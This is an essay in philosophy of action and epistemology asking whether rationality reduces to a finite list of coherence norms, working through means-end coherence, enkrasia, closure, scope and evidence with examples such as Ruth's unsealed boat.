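# Can Rationality Be Reduced to a List of Coherence Norms?

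## The question and the terms it needs

People judge agents to be rational or irrational by what those agents believe, want, intend and do. Few dispute that someone is irrational if they believe a flat contradiction, or if they firmly intend an end but refuse the one step that leads to it. Philosophers disagree about what makes these people irrational. Many hold that to be rational is to satisfy a short list of general norms that anyone could write down in advance. Others, many of them philosophers of action (who ask what it is to do something intentionally), hold that rationality consists in the way an agent's activities and states of mind make sense in light of one another, and that no list of norms captures it.

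Suppose Ruth is repairing an old wooden boat, which she intends to sail to her sister's wedding on an island in two weeks. The hull needs sealant. It is Thursday evening, and the only shop that stocks sealant closes for the season on Friday. Ruth believes that she will get the sealant only if she decides tonight to buy it, and that she will not sail without it. She has the money and a free morning, but she does not intend to buy it. She still intends to sail, and expects to spend Saturday sanding.

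One diagnosis is that Ruth violates a norm usually called means-end coherence. Stated carefully, the norm forbids intending to Φ, believing that you will Φ only if you now intend to Ψ, and failing to intend to Ψ, all at once. Ruth intends to sail to the wedding (Φ) and believes she will do so only if she now intends to buy sealant by Friday (Ψ), but she does not intend to buy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) uses two cases to show why the belief must be this specific. A dentist who intends to pull a tooth may believe that pulling it must hurt and still not intend the pain. She is not incoherent, because she expects to get the tooth out whether or not she intends to hurt anyone. A new student may intend to earn a doctorate without yet intending to hand in the final paperwork, because she trusts herself to form that intention when the day comes.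 Ruth has neither excuse, and she knows she has to decide tonight.

The other diagnosis starts from what Ruth is doing. She has spent a month of evenings on the hull, told her sister to look out for a sail, and turned down a seat on the ferry. Each of these made sense in light of the others, because the sanding was part of getting the boat ready, the boat was how she would arrive, and arriving that way meant something to both sisters. Without the sealant, they no longer make sense. On Saturday she will be sanding the hull of a boat she expects to stay on its trestles, for a crossing she still intends to make. On this diagnosis, the fault lies in her engagements taken together. An engagement is anything an agent is occupied with over time, such as a task, a project, a relationship or an inquiry.

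Ruth is irrational on either diagnosis, but the two diagnoses explain her irrationality differently. If the broken norm explains it, then the two attitudes she has and the intention she lacks are enough to make her irrational, and we could leave out the sister, the ferry and the month of evenings without changing the verdict or the reason for it. If the lost sense of her activities explains it, then the norm is a useful summary of how lives like hers commonly go wrong, and to the extent that it holds, it does so because of what it summarises.

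### Attitudes, coherence and reasons

In this debate, an attitude is a mental state with a content, such as a belief that it will rain, an intention to sail, a preference for the boat over the ferry, or a degree of confidence (a "credence") in the forecast. Worsnip, in *Coherence*, adds that attitudes are stances a person can adopt on the basis of reasons. This includes hope and suspended judgement but excludes pains, memories and perceptual experiences. Missing attitudes matter too, since part of what is wrong with Ruth is that she lacks an intention.

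A coherence norm forbids a combination of attitudes because of their kinds and contents, whatever the agent's circumstances. Two of Worsnip's examples show why the last clause matters. Believing p and believing not-p clash for every p and every believer. Believing that the cat has muddy paws also seems to clash with believing that it has not been outside, but the two don't clash if the owner knows that the cat has been playing in a tub of mud indoors. No coherence norm forbids this second pair, because whether anything is wrong with it depends on what the beliefs are about and what else the believer knows.

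Because coherence norms don't depend on any of that, people who agree on little else can agree that someone is incoherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist will disagree about which belief he should drop, but they don't have to settle that to see that he cannot reasonably keep both.

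Structural rationality is having attitudes that cohere with one another. Substantive rationality is responding correctly to one's reasons and evidence. Way (2022), in *Fitting Things Together*, a review of Worsnip's book of the same name, gives the examples of believing what the evidence supports and making sensible decisions. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, describe a case that supports distinguishing the two kinds of rationality. Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. He is already irrational, since all his evidence is against his being Superman. After several failed attempts to fly, he also comes to believe that he can't. He seems to have made a further mistake, but his evidence supports the new belief, so the further mistake can hardly be another failure to respond to evidence. His brother Tim also believes that he is Superman, and concludes that he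 can fly. Tim has more unsupported beliefs than Tom, but his beliefs are consistent and Tom's are not. A single notion of rationality can't easily account for both facts.

The same split appears in intentions. Fogal and Worsnip's Talia intends to count the blades of grass in her garden, which is a pointless project. She knows she must keep track of how many she has counted, but she can't be bothered to. She has no good reason to keep track, because she has no good reason to count. Something is still amiss when she intends to count but doesn't intend to keep track. Ruth's case would divide in the same way if she had read gale warnings for the whole fortnight. Buying the sealant would then remove her incoherence without making her any less likely to drown.

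Not everyone accepts that there are two kinds of rationality. John Broome, the best-known defender of a list of norms, uses "rational" only for coherence. Ralph Wedgwood broadens "coherence" to include every correct response to evidence, which merges the two notions. Others hope to explain incoherence as a kind of failure to respond to reasons.

How much a list would have to cover depends on whether rationality is only coherence. If it is, a list of coherence norms could capture all of it. Fogal and Worsnip think such a list leaves out too much, and their counterexample is hard to dismiss. A person in a mechanic's garage drinks from a glass whose contents look and smell like petrol, because he believes, despite this evidence, that it holds gin and tonic. His attitudes may be perfectly coherent. If he is irrational, as he surely is in ordinary speech, a defender of the list must either settle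 for capturing structural rationality or also find norms for responding to evidence.

### What "finite list" has to mean

A list of norms that named every contradiction to avoid would be infinitely long, because there are infinitely many propositions. It would have to forbid believing both that it is raining and that it is not, both that seven is prime and that it is not, and so on. A schema is a single line that covers all such cases, such as "do not believe p and not-p", where p stands for any proposition.

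A single schema for credences can rule out more combinations than even an infinite list could contain. The schema "let your credence in p and your credence in not-p add up to 1" rules out 0.7 paired with 0.4, along with every other pair of numbers between 0 and 1 that doesn't add up to 1. Logicians write down arithmetic in a similar way, with a few axioms and an induction schema that has infinitely many instances. The claim that rationality reduces to a finite list is therefore a claim about finitely many schemas, and the objection that people face endlessly many situations does not contradict it.

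The claim must also be strong enough to be worth denying. "Be rational" is one line long and covers every case, but only someone who already knows what is rational can apply it. Fogal and Worsnip raise much the same objection to a more serious candidate, "if your evidence decisively supports p, believe p". It looks like a schema because it contains a variable, but to find out which combinations of mental states it forbids, one must know which experiences support which propositions. This often depends on the particular content of both, and no general pattern captures how. For example, the smell from a glass supports the belief that it holds petrol because of what petrol smells like.

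We must therefore be able to tell whether a person has broken a norm on the list by looking only at the kinds of attitudes she has and the form of their contents.

### Three claims under the word "reduce"

In the weakest sense of "reduce", rationality reduces to a list of coherence norms if the list sorts rational agents from irrational ones, so that a person is rational exactly when she satisfies every norm on it. We can call this the sorting claim. It could be true without explaining what rationality is, just as litmus paper sorts acids from other liquids even though being an acid does not consist in turning the paper red.

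The identity claim is that being rational consists in satisfying the norms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writers on structural rationality commonly assume that agents are rational or irrational in virtue of satisfying or violating its requirements. Fogal and Worsnip call the strongest version "Coherentist Monism". On this view, rationality consists entirely in having attitudes that satisfy requirements of coherence. Heinzelmann, in *Rationality is not coherence*, describes much the same position as popular but rejects it because two of the usual norms can conflict, so that no agent could satisfy both.

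The agency claim says that having a mind or being an agent consists in satisfying the list, or enough of it. Lee (2020), in *The Real Myth of Coherence*, defends a related view. For Lee, the coherence requirements are principles that describe how belief and intention operate, not norms, and under some conditions a person whose attitudes violate them does not count as believing or intending. If Ruth gives her full attention to her plan and her refusal to buy the sealant, and feels no pull to revise anything, perhaps she does not intend to sail and only likes the idea of it. Donald Davidson's account of action and interpretation is the most famous source of ideas like these.

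The identity claim entails the sorting claim, which conflicts with a strict reading of the agency claim. If an agent had to satisfy every norm to have a mind, no agent could violate one, and the list could not separate rational agents from irrational ones. Some philosophers argue on similar grounds that the supposed requirements of coherence are not requirements, because a genuine requirement must be one that somebody could violate, and nobody can violate these. Anyone who wants to keep both the sorting claim and the agency claim has to loosen the agency claim and say that a mind needs only a fair measure of coherence, or needs it only under favourable conditions.

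An argument can refute one of these claims without refuting all three. If somebody satisfies every norm but is still irrational, the sorting and identity claims are both false, but it may still be true that nobody could have beliefs and intentions without being largely coherent. If the norms hold only because of something deeper, the identity claim is false, though the list may still sort people correctly. If a thoroughly incoherent creature could still have beliefs and intentions, that would refute the agency claim but have no bearing on whether the creature was rational.

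### The two views

The list view is that being rational consists in satisfying finitely many general norms that can be stated in advance. In the usual version of the view, these are coherence norms, which forbid certain combinations of attitudes. *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) gives five examples, each of which forbids having one attitude together with another, or having one without another. The details of a case, such as Ruth's boat and Ruth's sister, enter only as values for the variables in these norms. A defender of the view can still think that evidence and reasons matter. She may hold that responding to them is something other than rationality, or that further general norms will cover it. The view is appealing because it would give an exact account of what a person has done wrong without requiring agreement about what is worth doing.

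On the interlinking view, being rational consists in an agent's engagements making sense in the light of one another, and the listed norms are partial summaries of this. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, an essay on AI that borrows its notion of a practice from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, comes close to this view when it says that a rational action belongs to a practice, such as mathematics or friendship, roughly as a note belongs to a melody. Students of harmony learn to avoid parallel fifths, usually with good reason. But a tune can obey all such rules and still lack direction, and this fault is not a breach of one more rule. Someone who holds the interlinking view can agree that Ruth is means-end incoherent, and will add that the missing intention is a failure because of the sealant's place in the repair, the repair's place in the voyage, and the voyage's place in Ruth's dealings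 with her sister.

In *Coherence and Incoherence*, Risberg and Fogal (2025) make a related complaint from within the literature on coherence. They object that most writers count attitudes as coherent so long as they are not incoherent, which misses the difference between attitudes that support one another and attitudes that are unrelated. Ruth's belief that the hull leaks, her preference for plums over pears and her intention to ring the dentist break no norm, but they don't support one another either. This is some reason to favor the interlinking view, though Risberg and Fogal's remedy is a better theory of how attitudes support one another, which is much less than a theory of engagements. The interlinking view also needs an account of what it is for engagements to make sense together. Without one, the phrase "make sense together" may be no more informative than "be rational" was.

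Neither label is standard, and neither view has an established group of defenders. Philosophers of action are divided. Michael Bratman, whose work on intention is central to that field, defends norms of coherence and ties the reason for satisfying them to self-governance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others think we explain an act by showing how the agent's reasons made it intelligible to him. This fits the interlinking view. Most philosophers of action have taken explanations by reasons to be causal explanations of some kind, which is compatible with either view.

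One can reject both the list view and the interlinking view. Some sceptics hold that every general coherence norm has counterexamples, and they explain the irrationality of incoherence in other ways. Daniel Fogal appeals to pressure that attitudes exert on one another, which comes in degrees. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio appeals to bad dispositions that are manifested in incoherent attitudes. Neither proposal needs to mention engagements, so the failure of the list view would not be enough to establish the interlinking view.

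## The norms on the list and the case for stopping there

There is no official list, but defenders and critics of the list view mostly work with the same few norms and argue about their wording. Daoust (2023), in *Coherence, First-Personal Deliberation, and Crossword Puzzles*, states four norms in one line each and calls his list partial. The table below has six. B stands for "believes that", I for "intends to", O for "ought to" and R for "rationality requires that". Every norm except persistence concerns attitudes the agent has at the same time.

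| Norm | What it forbids | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Belief consistency | believing p and believing not-p | R¬(Bp ∧ B¬p) |
| Intention consistency | intending to Φ and intending not to Φ | R¬(IΦ ∧ I¬Φ) |
| Means-end coherence | intending to Φ, believing that you will Φ only if you now intend to Ψ, and not intending to Ψ | R¬(IΦ ∧ B(Φ → IΨ) ∧ ¬IΨ) |
| Enkrasia | believing that you ought to Φ and not intending to Φ | R¬(BOΦ ∧ ¬IΦ) |
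| Persistence of intention | intending to Φ at one time and not at a later time, without reconsidering (C) in between | R¬(I₁Φ ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬I₂Φ) |
| Closure under inference | believing p, believing that if p then q, and not believing q | R¬(Bp ∧ B(p → q) ∧ ¬Bq) |

Each norm on the list is a schema with blanks to fill in. In *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, Broome fills in his version of the means-end norm with the example of the Queen, who intends one evening to catch a plane at ten the next morning and must be awake at six to do it. She need not intend to be awake at six if she expects to be awake then anyway, just as the dentist need not intend the pain.

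Belief consistency, as stated in the table, rules out only direct contradictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. No two of these beliefs contradict each other, but they cannot all be true. To rule out this combination, the list needs a wider norm against jointly inconsistent sets of beliefs.

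Whether Enkrasia is true depends on which sense of "ought" it uses. A guest can believe that by the rules of etiquette she ought to stay for the speeches, and still leave early without any incoherence. In his *Précis* (2015) of the book *Rationality Through Reasoning*, Broome uses the norm itself to identify the sense he means, which is the "ought" for which rationality requires you to intend what you believe you ought to do. This "ought" belongs to a particular person and takes everything into account. Choosing a sense of the word to make the norm true seems slightly circular, but it does no harm if people really have beliefs about what they ought to do in that sense. Broome also calls the one-line version rough in *Reasons and rationality*. It fits badly, for example, when someone believes that she ought to be asleep by midnight but knows that intending to fall asleep will keep her awake.

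The persistence norm rules out a fault that can't be seen at any single moment. Suppose that Ruth intends on Monday to sail to the wedding, on Tuesday to take the ferry instead, and on Wednesday to sail again, all without reconsidering. Her attitudes cohere on each day, but she has still violated the norm. Reconsidering is something a person does, so this norm already concerns more than which attitudes she has. Wishful thinking may call for another such norm, since the fault seems to lie in how the belief was formed, and the wish and the belief need not conflict. A complete list would probably have to govern how people form and drop attitudes as well as which ones they hold together.

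Norms that require a person's attitudes to cohere at each moment leave her no time to adjust them. Someone who has just learned something surprising needs a little while to bring her other attitudes into line, and nobody would call her irrational for that. A norm could allow for the delay, but the right allowance seems to vary with the person and the situation, and no one has yet found a principled way to set it.

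### How closure had to shrink

The simplest form of closure requires you to believe everything that follows from what you believe, which is much more than the version in the table requires. It cannot be right, because anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would then be irrational not to believe every theorem, including those nobody has proved. One repair limits the norm to entailments that the thinker recognises. The version in the table does something similar, because it applies only when the thinker already believes that if p then q.

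The repair does nothing about entailments that are too obvious to miss. If it is Thursday, it follows that it is Thursday or the moon is made of cheese, that it is Thursday or seven is even, and so on without end. Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, objects that minds are finite and that it would be irrational to fill one's memory with such consequences. He grants that people implicitly believe infinitely many things. Most people, for example, believe that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002 without ever having thought about it. Only explicit beliefs take up room, and they are the ones we revise when we reason. Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022), in *In Defense of Clutter*, quote Harman's later slogan for this objection: "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities".

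Broome responds by restricting the norm to thinkers who care whether q. It then forbids failing to believe q while believing p, believing that if p then q, and caring whether q. Others would replace "cares whether q" with "attends to q". Under either condition, the norm still concerns only the thinker's mind, and caring whether something is so is plausibly an attitude like any other. But someone who holds the interlinking view will notice that the consequences a thinker needs to draw now depend on what she is occupied with. Ruth, for example, cares tonight whether the shop will be open tomorrow because of the hull, and she cares about the hull because of the wedding.

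Harman also objects that a conclusion can be less likely than each of the beliefs it follows from. Requiring that the person care about q does not answer this objection. If someone has twenty independent beliefs, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all twenty are true is about 36 per cent. She may care whether they are all true and still be right not to believe that they are. (The preface paradox, discussed later, starts from the same point.) The norm needs either a further restriction or an argument that she is irrational not to believe it.

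He also points out that modus ponens, the principle that p and "if p then q" together imply q, does not determine what anyone should believe. If q is absurd, it may be sensible to give up p. This is an objection to closure only if closure requires the thinker to believe q. If closure merely forbids believing both premises without believing q, giving up p satisfies it too.

### Wide and narrow scope

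The same ambiguity affects every norm on the list, and it matters most when the attitudes are appalling. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. Suppose that she does not intend to do it. She is akratic, and there are two ways to write the norm that she breaks:

- Narrow scope: BOΦ → R(IΦ). If Ava believes that she ought to do it, then rationality requires her to intend it.
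- Wide scope: R(BOΦ → IΦ). Rationality requires of Ava that, if she believes that she ought to do it, she intends it.

In the wide version, "rationality requires" governs the whole conditional, so this version is equivalent to the line in the table, which forbids having the belief without the intention. Ava can comply by forming the intention or by dropping the belief. Under the narrow version, she can comply only by coming to intend the killing. If she dropped the belief, the requirement would no longer apply to her, but she would not have complied with it.

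The two versions also have different consequences. If the narrow norm, BOΦ → R(IΦ), holds and Ava has the belief, BOΦ, then R(IΦ) follows by modus ponens, which means that rationality requires Ava to intend to extinguish all human life. Philosophers call this step detachment. The wide norm does not allow it, because the conditional is inside the requirement and modus ponens does not apply there. Reaching the same conclusion would require a further principle, that whenever p is true and rationality requires that if p then q, rationality requires q. Most people who work on this reject that principle.

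Combined with the popular view that we have reason to do whatever rationality requires of us, the narrow norm implies that Ava has given herself a reason to intend mass killing simply by forming a deranged belief. This is called bootstrapping, and hardly anyone is willing to accept it.

There is still a case for narrow scope. Someone who believes that she ought to visit her father, and on that basis forms an intention to go, has reasoned well. If she instead notices that she has no intention of going, and on that basis stops believing that she ought to, she has merely excused herself from going. Both changes satisfy the wide norm. Broome and other defenders of wide scope reply that the second change violates a different norm, one that forbids basing certain attitudes on certain others. Adding this norm to the list is not a serious problem, but a critic can fairly ask where it comes from.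 It cannot come from enkrasia, since dropping the belief is one way to satisfy that norm.

Wide scope is harder to defend for norms that span two times. Suppose rationality requires that a person who believes on Monday that she ought to Φ intends on Tuesday to Φ. By Tuesday she can no longer change what she believed on Monday, so she can comply only by intending to Φ, and the requirement to intend seems to detach. This is less of a problem for persistence of intention, because a person who no longer wants to keep Monday's intention can reconsider it.

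Some philosophers think that even if the norm has wide scope, Ava has a reason to intend the killing. Joseph Raz holds that a reason to bring something about is also a reason to do whatever would help to achieve it. Forming the intention would make Ava coherent, so any reason she has to be coherent is also a reason to form it. Kieran Setiya relies only on the weaker principle that reasons carry over to necessary means. If Ava cannot give up her belief, intending the killing is her only way to become coherent. Broome rejects both principles. Michael Bratman replies to Setiya that the reason for being coherent does not apply to someone who is psychologically unable to change the attitudes concerned.

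The list view can survive even if Raz and Setiya are right. Their arguments threaten the claim that everyone has a reason to be coherent, which goes beyond the claim that being rational consists in coherence. Broome compares rationality to fashion, which prescribes that men do not wear bell-bottom trousers. Whether any man has a reason to obey is a separate question. Broome believes that rationality does give us reasons, but he admits in the *Précis* that he cannot demonstrate this, and he does not let his account depend on it.

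### The argument, premise by premise

So far we have norms that seem roughly right once someone has worded them carefully. The list view needs much more than that, and the case for it, assembled from several authors, runs like this:

1. A person can be irrational in not intending to do something that she has no reason to do.
2. So her irrationality does not consist in ignoring a reason to do it. A separate requirement of coherence explains it.
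3. How rational someone is depends only on her mind, whereas what she has reason to do depends partly on the world outside it.
4. We can tell that a combination of attitudes is irrational from the kinds of attitude involved and the form of their contents, without knowing the person's circumstances.
5. So being rational consists in avoiding the combinations that finitely many schemas forbid.

The first step in the case comes from Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983). Many philosophers then held that all of a person's reasons depend on her desires or ends. One argument for this view started from the fact that it is irrational not to intend the means you believe necessary for your ends. Anyone who fails to intend them, the argument went, is failing to respond to a reason, so ends must be a source of reasons. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Darwall's reply, Jo intends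 to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver, yet does not intend to use one. Jo is irrational, but if the argument were good, Jo would also have a strong reason to use the cleaver. Darwall rejects the first inference because Jo has violated a requirement of coherence, which implies nothing about what reasons Jo has.

This is persuasive about the cleaver, but Jo is ignoring an overwhelming reason not to intend to kill Jay at all. Perhaps incoherent people always have at least one attitude that goes against their reasons, and "incoherence" is just our name for the cases where we can tell this without knowing which attitude it is. Niko Kolodny has defended a similar view. Broome calls it the myth theory because it implies that separate requirements of coherence are a myth.

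In Broome's counterexample, you are considering a trip to Paris, and neither your reasons for going nor your reasons for staying outweigh the others. They permit you to intend to go and to intend not to go. They may even permit both intentions at once, since having both would lead you to prepare for either outcome. You would then be responding correctly to your reasons without being fully rational. To avoid this result, Kolodny denies that contradictory intentions always make a person less than fully rational, which Broome calls "a desperate expedient". Broome seems right about someone who has settled both on going and on not going. Kolodny's denial is more plausible for someone who has booked the train and also accepted a dinner invitation at home for the same night, but she sounds like a person who has not yet decided.

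Broome adds a case in which reasons and coherence conflict. A demon will destroy the world unless you have some contradictory beliefs. You then have every reason to have them, but if you do, you will not be fully rational. One reason can outweigh another, but breaching a coherence norm counts against your rationality whatever you stood to gain by it, and even if you see nothing wrong with contradictions. Broome calls this "strict liability", a term from law.

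In Broome's example, Lois has a piece of fish in front of her that contains salmonella, but she has no idea that it does. The salmonella is a decisive reason for her not to eat the fish, but she is not irrational if she eats it. If the fish were clean and everything in Lois's mind were the same, she would have different reasons but be exactly as rational. Broome concludes that being rational cannot be the same as responding correctly to reasons. He thinks this follows from the meaning of the word "rational". The word appears in English in 1398, and for about two hundred years people applied it only to creatures, souls and other things that could have the faculty of reason. We now speak of rational city plans, but he takes that use to derive from the rationality of people's minds.

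The obvious reply is that rationality requires us to respond only to the reasons available to us, those our evidence reveals. Lois has the same evidence at both dinners, so on this view too she is equally rational at both. Kiesewetter defends a version of this view in *Rationality as reasons-responsiveness*. According to Broome, Kiesewetter wants to keep the common-sense idea that reasons are often facts about the world, such as a child's injury. To fit such facts into the mind, he relies on Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is what she knows, and that knowing is a mental state. Broome objects that this merely expands the idea of the mind to include whatever facts happen to be reasons.

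Broome's second argument concerns what people do rather than what they have reason to do. Suppose you have reason to insure your house. You fill in the form and pay the premium without reading a clause that excludes houses with cedar shingle roofs like yours. You never make a claim and never find out. Your mind is just as it would have been if the policy had covered you, but you have not done what your reasons required. One could answer that rationality requires only that you intend to insure the house. Broome thinks this gets the reason wrong, because what is in your interest is to have insurance. That is true, but one can still hold that your reason to insure the house makes it rational to intend to insure it, and that rationality does not also require the policy to cover you.

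The fish example therefore refutes the crude view that rational people respond to all the facts, but not the view that they respond to the reasons available to them. It also supports the list less than it first seems to. Even if rationality depends only on the mind, minds contain smells, memories and glimpses as well as beliefs and intentions, and none of the norms in the table covers smells.

Broome has a better argument. To respond to your reasons you often have to reason, for example by working out a means to your end and then coming to intend it. The rules of reasoning are the same whether you start from true beliefs and decent intentions or from false beliefs and wicked ones. Jo's reasoning toward the cleaver can be as correct as a cook's. So even if people who respond correctly to reasons always end up coherent, the standards of correct reasoning do not come from their reasons. This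 is a strong argument against reducing the norms to reasons, but it does not show that the norms are all there is to rationality.

Whether it is sensible for someone to intend to go to medical school depends on her chances of getting through, the cost, and whether she would enjoy being a doctor. But if she intends to go, believes that she must take the entrance exam to do so, and does not intend to take it, we can tell that something is wrong without knowing any of this. The list view has a simple explanation, which is that this combination of attitudes is itself what makes her irrational, so we don't need to know anything else.

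The explanation is good, but it has two weaknesses. First, it is sometimes hasty to judge someone irrational from the pattern of their attitudes alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a man who intends to arrive on time and believes that he will do so only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he is unwilling to do. He breaks the norm. Then we learn that he gives himself a very small chance of making it by bicycle, and it is less clear that he is irrational to keep intending to be punctual. A defender can say that he only aims to arrive on time and doesn't strictly intend to, but then we need to know more about him to tell which attitudes he has. Second, a pattern can reveal a fault that consists in something else, so sorting cases correctly by their pattern doesn't show that the pattern is what makes them irrational.

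### Bratman on what plans are for

The argument so far does not explain why anyone should want to satisfy the norms on intention. Bratman's answer starts from the fact that people have limited time and attention and cannot work out afresh at every moment what to do. A plan lets Ruth settle a question in advance, and it lets her sister, who now expects a sail, settle some questions of her own. Plans usually start out incomplete, as when Ruth decides to sail and leaves the details until later.

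Plans can play this role only under certain conditions. Ruth must be able to carry out all her plans together, given what she believes, so her intentions need to be consistent. She has to work out the means in time, or the plan will fail. And she has to keep the plan unless she gets a reason to reconsider it, because otherwise neither she nor her sister could make further plans based on it. These conditions explain three of the norms in the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar argument from Kiesewetter, that people who keep intentions they will not carry out are liable to waste resources. Ruth is an example, since she is sanding a hull that will not leave its trestles.

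But a habit can be worth having without being worth following every time. Ruth might sometimes drop a plan on a whim and lose nothing. Bratman has since tied the reason for coherence to self-governance, arguing that a person is not directing her own life to the extent that her intentions conflict. Critics question whether self-governance always requires coherence, and whether everyone always has a reason to govern herself.

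Bratman's defence also gives more support to the version of the list view on which the norms distinguish well-functioning planners from badly functioning ones than to the version on which being rational simply consists in satisfying the norms. It suggests that the norms do distinguish these planners, and explains why by appealing to the role of plans in the life of a limited agent. A mind with unlimited attention could reconsider everything at every moment, and it is hard to see why the norm of persistence should bind it. Anyone who holds the second version will therefore have to treat Bratman's account as an explanation of why rationality is useful to us, and find a different explanation of what makes the norms hold.

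### Does evidence belong on the list?

The man in the garage who drinks petrol because he believes it is gin and tonic can satisfy all six norms. Even inter-level coherence, one of the norms that Daoust lists, does not rule out his belief. It requires you to believe p if you believe that you have decisive evidence for p, so it compares a belief with another belief about the evidence, not with the evidence itself. If the man thinks that good gin smells the way his drink does, he satisfies this norm.

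Broome could say that the man is not irrational, only bad at responding to reasons. He maintains that ordinary speakers never use "rational" to mean responsive to reasons. Suppose you ought to turn left but firmly believe, on strong but misleading evidence, that you ought to turn right. Broome says nobody would call it rational for you to turn left. Fogal and Worsnip reply that this example counts only against tying rationality to reasons outside your evidence. If rationality concerns the reasons your evidence gives you, it need not require you to turn left. They also point out that Broome, in a similar passage elsewhere, assumes that good evidence for a false belief keeps it from being irrational, which treats fitting the evidence as part of being rational.

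A defender of the list may want to add a norm of evidence-responsiveness, on which you should believe p if your evidence decisively supports p. She can argue that this norm belongs on the list because incoherence is a clash between mental states, and you have something as evidence only if it registers somewhere in your mind. On this view, a man who smells petrol and believes that he is holding gin has two mental states that clash.

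Fogal and Worsnip answer that not every bad relation between mental states is incoherence. The norms in the table have wide scope, so a person can satisfy them by revising any of the attitudes involved, but the man in the garage cannot satisfy the norm at issue by revising what he smells. As we saw, this norm is also not a true schema. Broome cannot accept it, because evidence for a belief is a reason for it, and he denies that rationality consists in responding to reasons. On Fogal and Worsnip's view, a list that includes this norm is no longer a list of coherence patterns. They assign the norm to substantive rationality, which they distinguish from structural rationality.

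Ralph Wedgwood counts every failure to respond to one's evidence as incoherence. On his view, as Fogal and Worsnip report it, separating the two is "a distinction without a difference". They reply with an example set in August 2020, before the American presidential election. Suppose the evidence does not support being 95 per cent confident that Joe Biden will be president the next year. One person misjudges the evidence, thinks that it supports 95 per cent confidence, and is 95 per cent confident. Another judges correctly that it does not, but is 95 per cent confident anyway. Both are more confident than they should be, but only the second person's confidence conflicts with her own judgment of the evidence. If we call them both incoherent, we need a new word for the second person's particular fault.

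Wedgwood can accept that difference and say that there are two ways of being incoherent, but he cannot keep the feature that made the list attractive. The argument for the list needed both the premise that rationality depends only on the mind and the premise that a pattern is enough to show that someone is irrational, and his view fits only the first.

A defender might try to use probability to put evidence into a schema. Conditionalization, the usual rule for learning from evidence, requires that on learning e your new confidence in p equal your old confidence in "p and e" divided by your old confidence in e. The rule refers to no particular subject matter. But suppose that before he entered the garage the man gave a probability of 2 per cent to smelling petrol from the glass, and 1.9 per cent to smelling petrol from it while it held gin and tonic. When he sniffs and smells petrol, he follows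 the rule exactly, dividing 1.9 by 2, and becomes 95 per cent confident that he is holding gin and tonic. To fault him, the list would have to include a norm about which starting probabilities are reasonable, and that norm would have to refer to petrol.

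## Whether anything unites the norms

The proposed coherence norms come from several traditions. Enkrasia comes from Aristotle's ethics, the rules for credences from Bayesian theories of evidence, and the ban on cyclical preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) from decision theory. *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence* (Daoust 2023) counts at least 25 published candidates and notes that Kiesewetter needed two book chapters to examine four of them. Broome defends his norms one by one, mostly by intuition. On whether he can give a general method for finding them, he writes, "I am sorry to say I cannot."

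Defenders of the list view claim that finitely many norms capture rationality, but without a principle that unites those norms, they can't explain why a candidate belongs on the list or tell when the list is complete.

A norm can have the form of a coherence norm without being one. In *What is (in)coherence?*, Worsnip invents a norm against hoping that p while having a credence of 0.6 in p. It forbids a combination of attitudes whatever the circumstances, as a coherence norm should, but there is nothing wrong with hoping for rain and being 60 per cent confident of getting it. We can't exclude such norms by asking which norms we have reason to obey, because many people who accept the coherence norms doubt that we have reason to obey any of them. Broome's comparison with fashion doesn't help either. Convention determines what fashion requires, as Worsnip points out about Victorian etiquette,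 but it isn't what makes contradictory beliefs clash.

Intuitions alone can't always settle which combinations of intentions are irrational. Brunero, in *Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*, describes a shopper who knows that a farmer grows five kinds of fruit and brings a random four of them to market each day. The shopper has a separate intention to buy each of the five. Brunero finds this plainly irrational. Daoust describes Michelle, who plans to visit each of 20 cathedrals on a trip. She can afford only 19, but she expects at least one to be closed for repairs. Her plans seem sensible, and some philosophers conclude from cases like hers that intentions come in degrees. Yet Michelle and the shopper have the same pattern of attitudes, since each intends to do every one of several things and knows that she won't do them all. Either the numbers matter or one of the verdicts is wrong,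 and we can't determine which from a list drawn from intuitions. If intentions do come in degrees, the list will also need norms for those degrees.

### An undefined word

The usual answer is that all the norms forbid incoherence. This is informative only if "incoherent" means more than "forbidden by one of the norms", so Daoust looked for a definition. Niko Kolodny's article "Why Be Rational?" (2005), which much of the current debate grew out of, equates what rationality requires with what coherence requires. The article does not define coherence, and neither do the works by Thomas Scanlon, Donald Davidson, John Broome and Jay Wallace to which it refers readers.

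Daoust then mapped the citations between much-cited works on coherence in several fields, and found that the debate about rationality formed a fairly isolated cluster. Borrowing a definition from ethics or epistemology would not have worked well anyway. Writers in those fields usually call beliefs coherent only if they support one another, but unrelated attitudes, such as Ruth's views on the hull and on plums, can satisfy the norms.

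### Attitudes that do not survive inspection

Worsnip offers a definition of incoherence meant to unite the norms. A set of attitudes is incoherent if and only if having those attitudes partly consists in being disposed, under "full transparency", to give up at least one of them. Under full transparency, a person knows and consciously believes that she has the attitudes, without deceiving herself or keeping them in separate compartments of her mind. She need not recognise that they clash. As in Worsnip's earlier examples, the lack of an attitude can count as part of the set.

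Suppose you know that your friend's partner is cheating on her. You intend to tell her and know that you can do so only by calling her today, but you don't intend to call. This is easy to imagine if you find the call awkward and don't quite connect your intention to tell her with the need to call today, but much harder if you announce that you absolutely intend to tell her, that calling today is the only way, and that you don't intend to call. Worsnip says this sounds like a joke. We would conclude that you only wish you could tell her.

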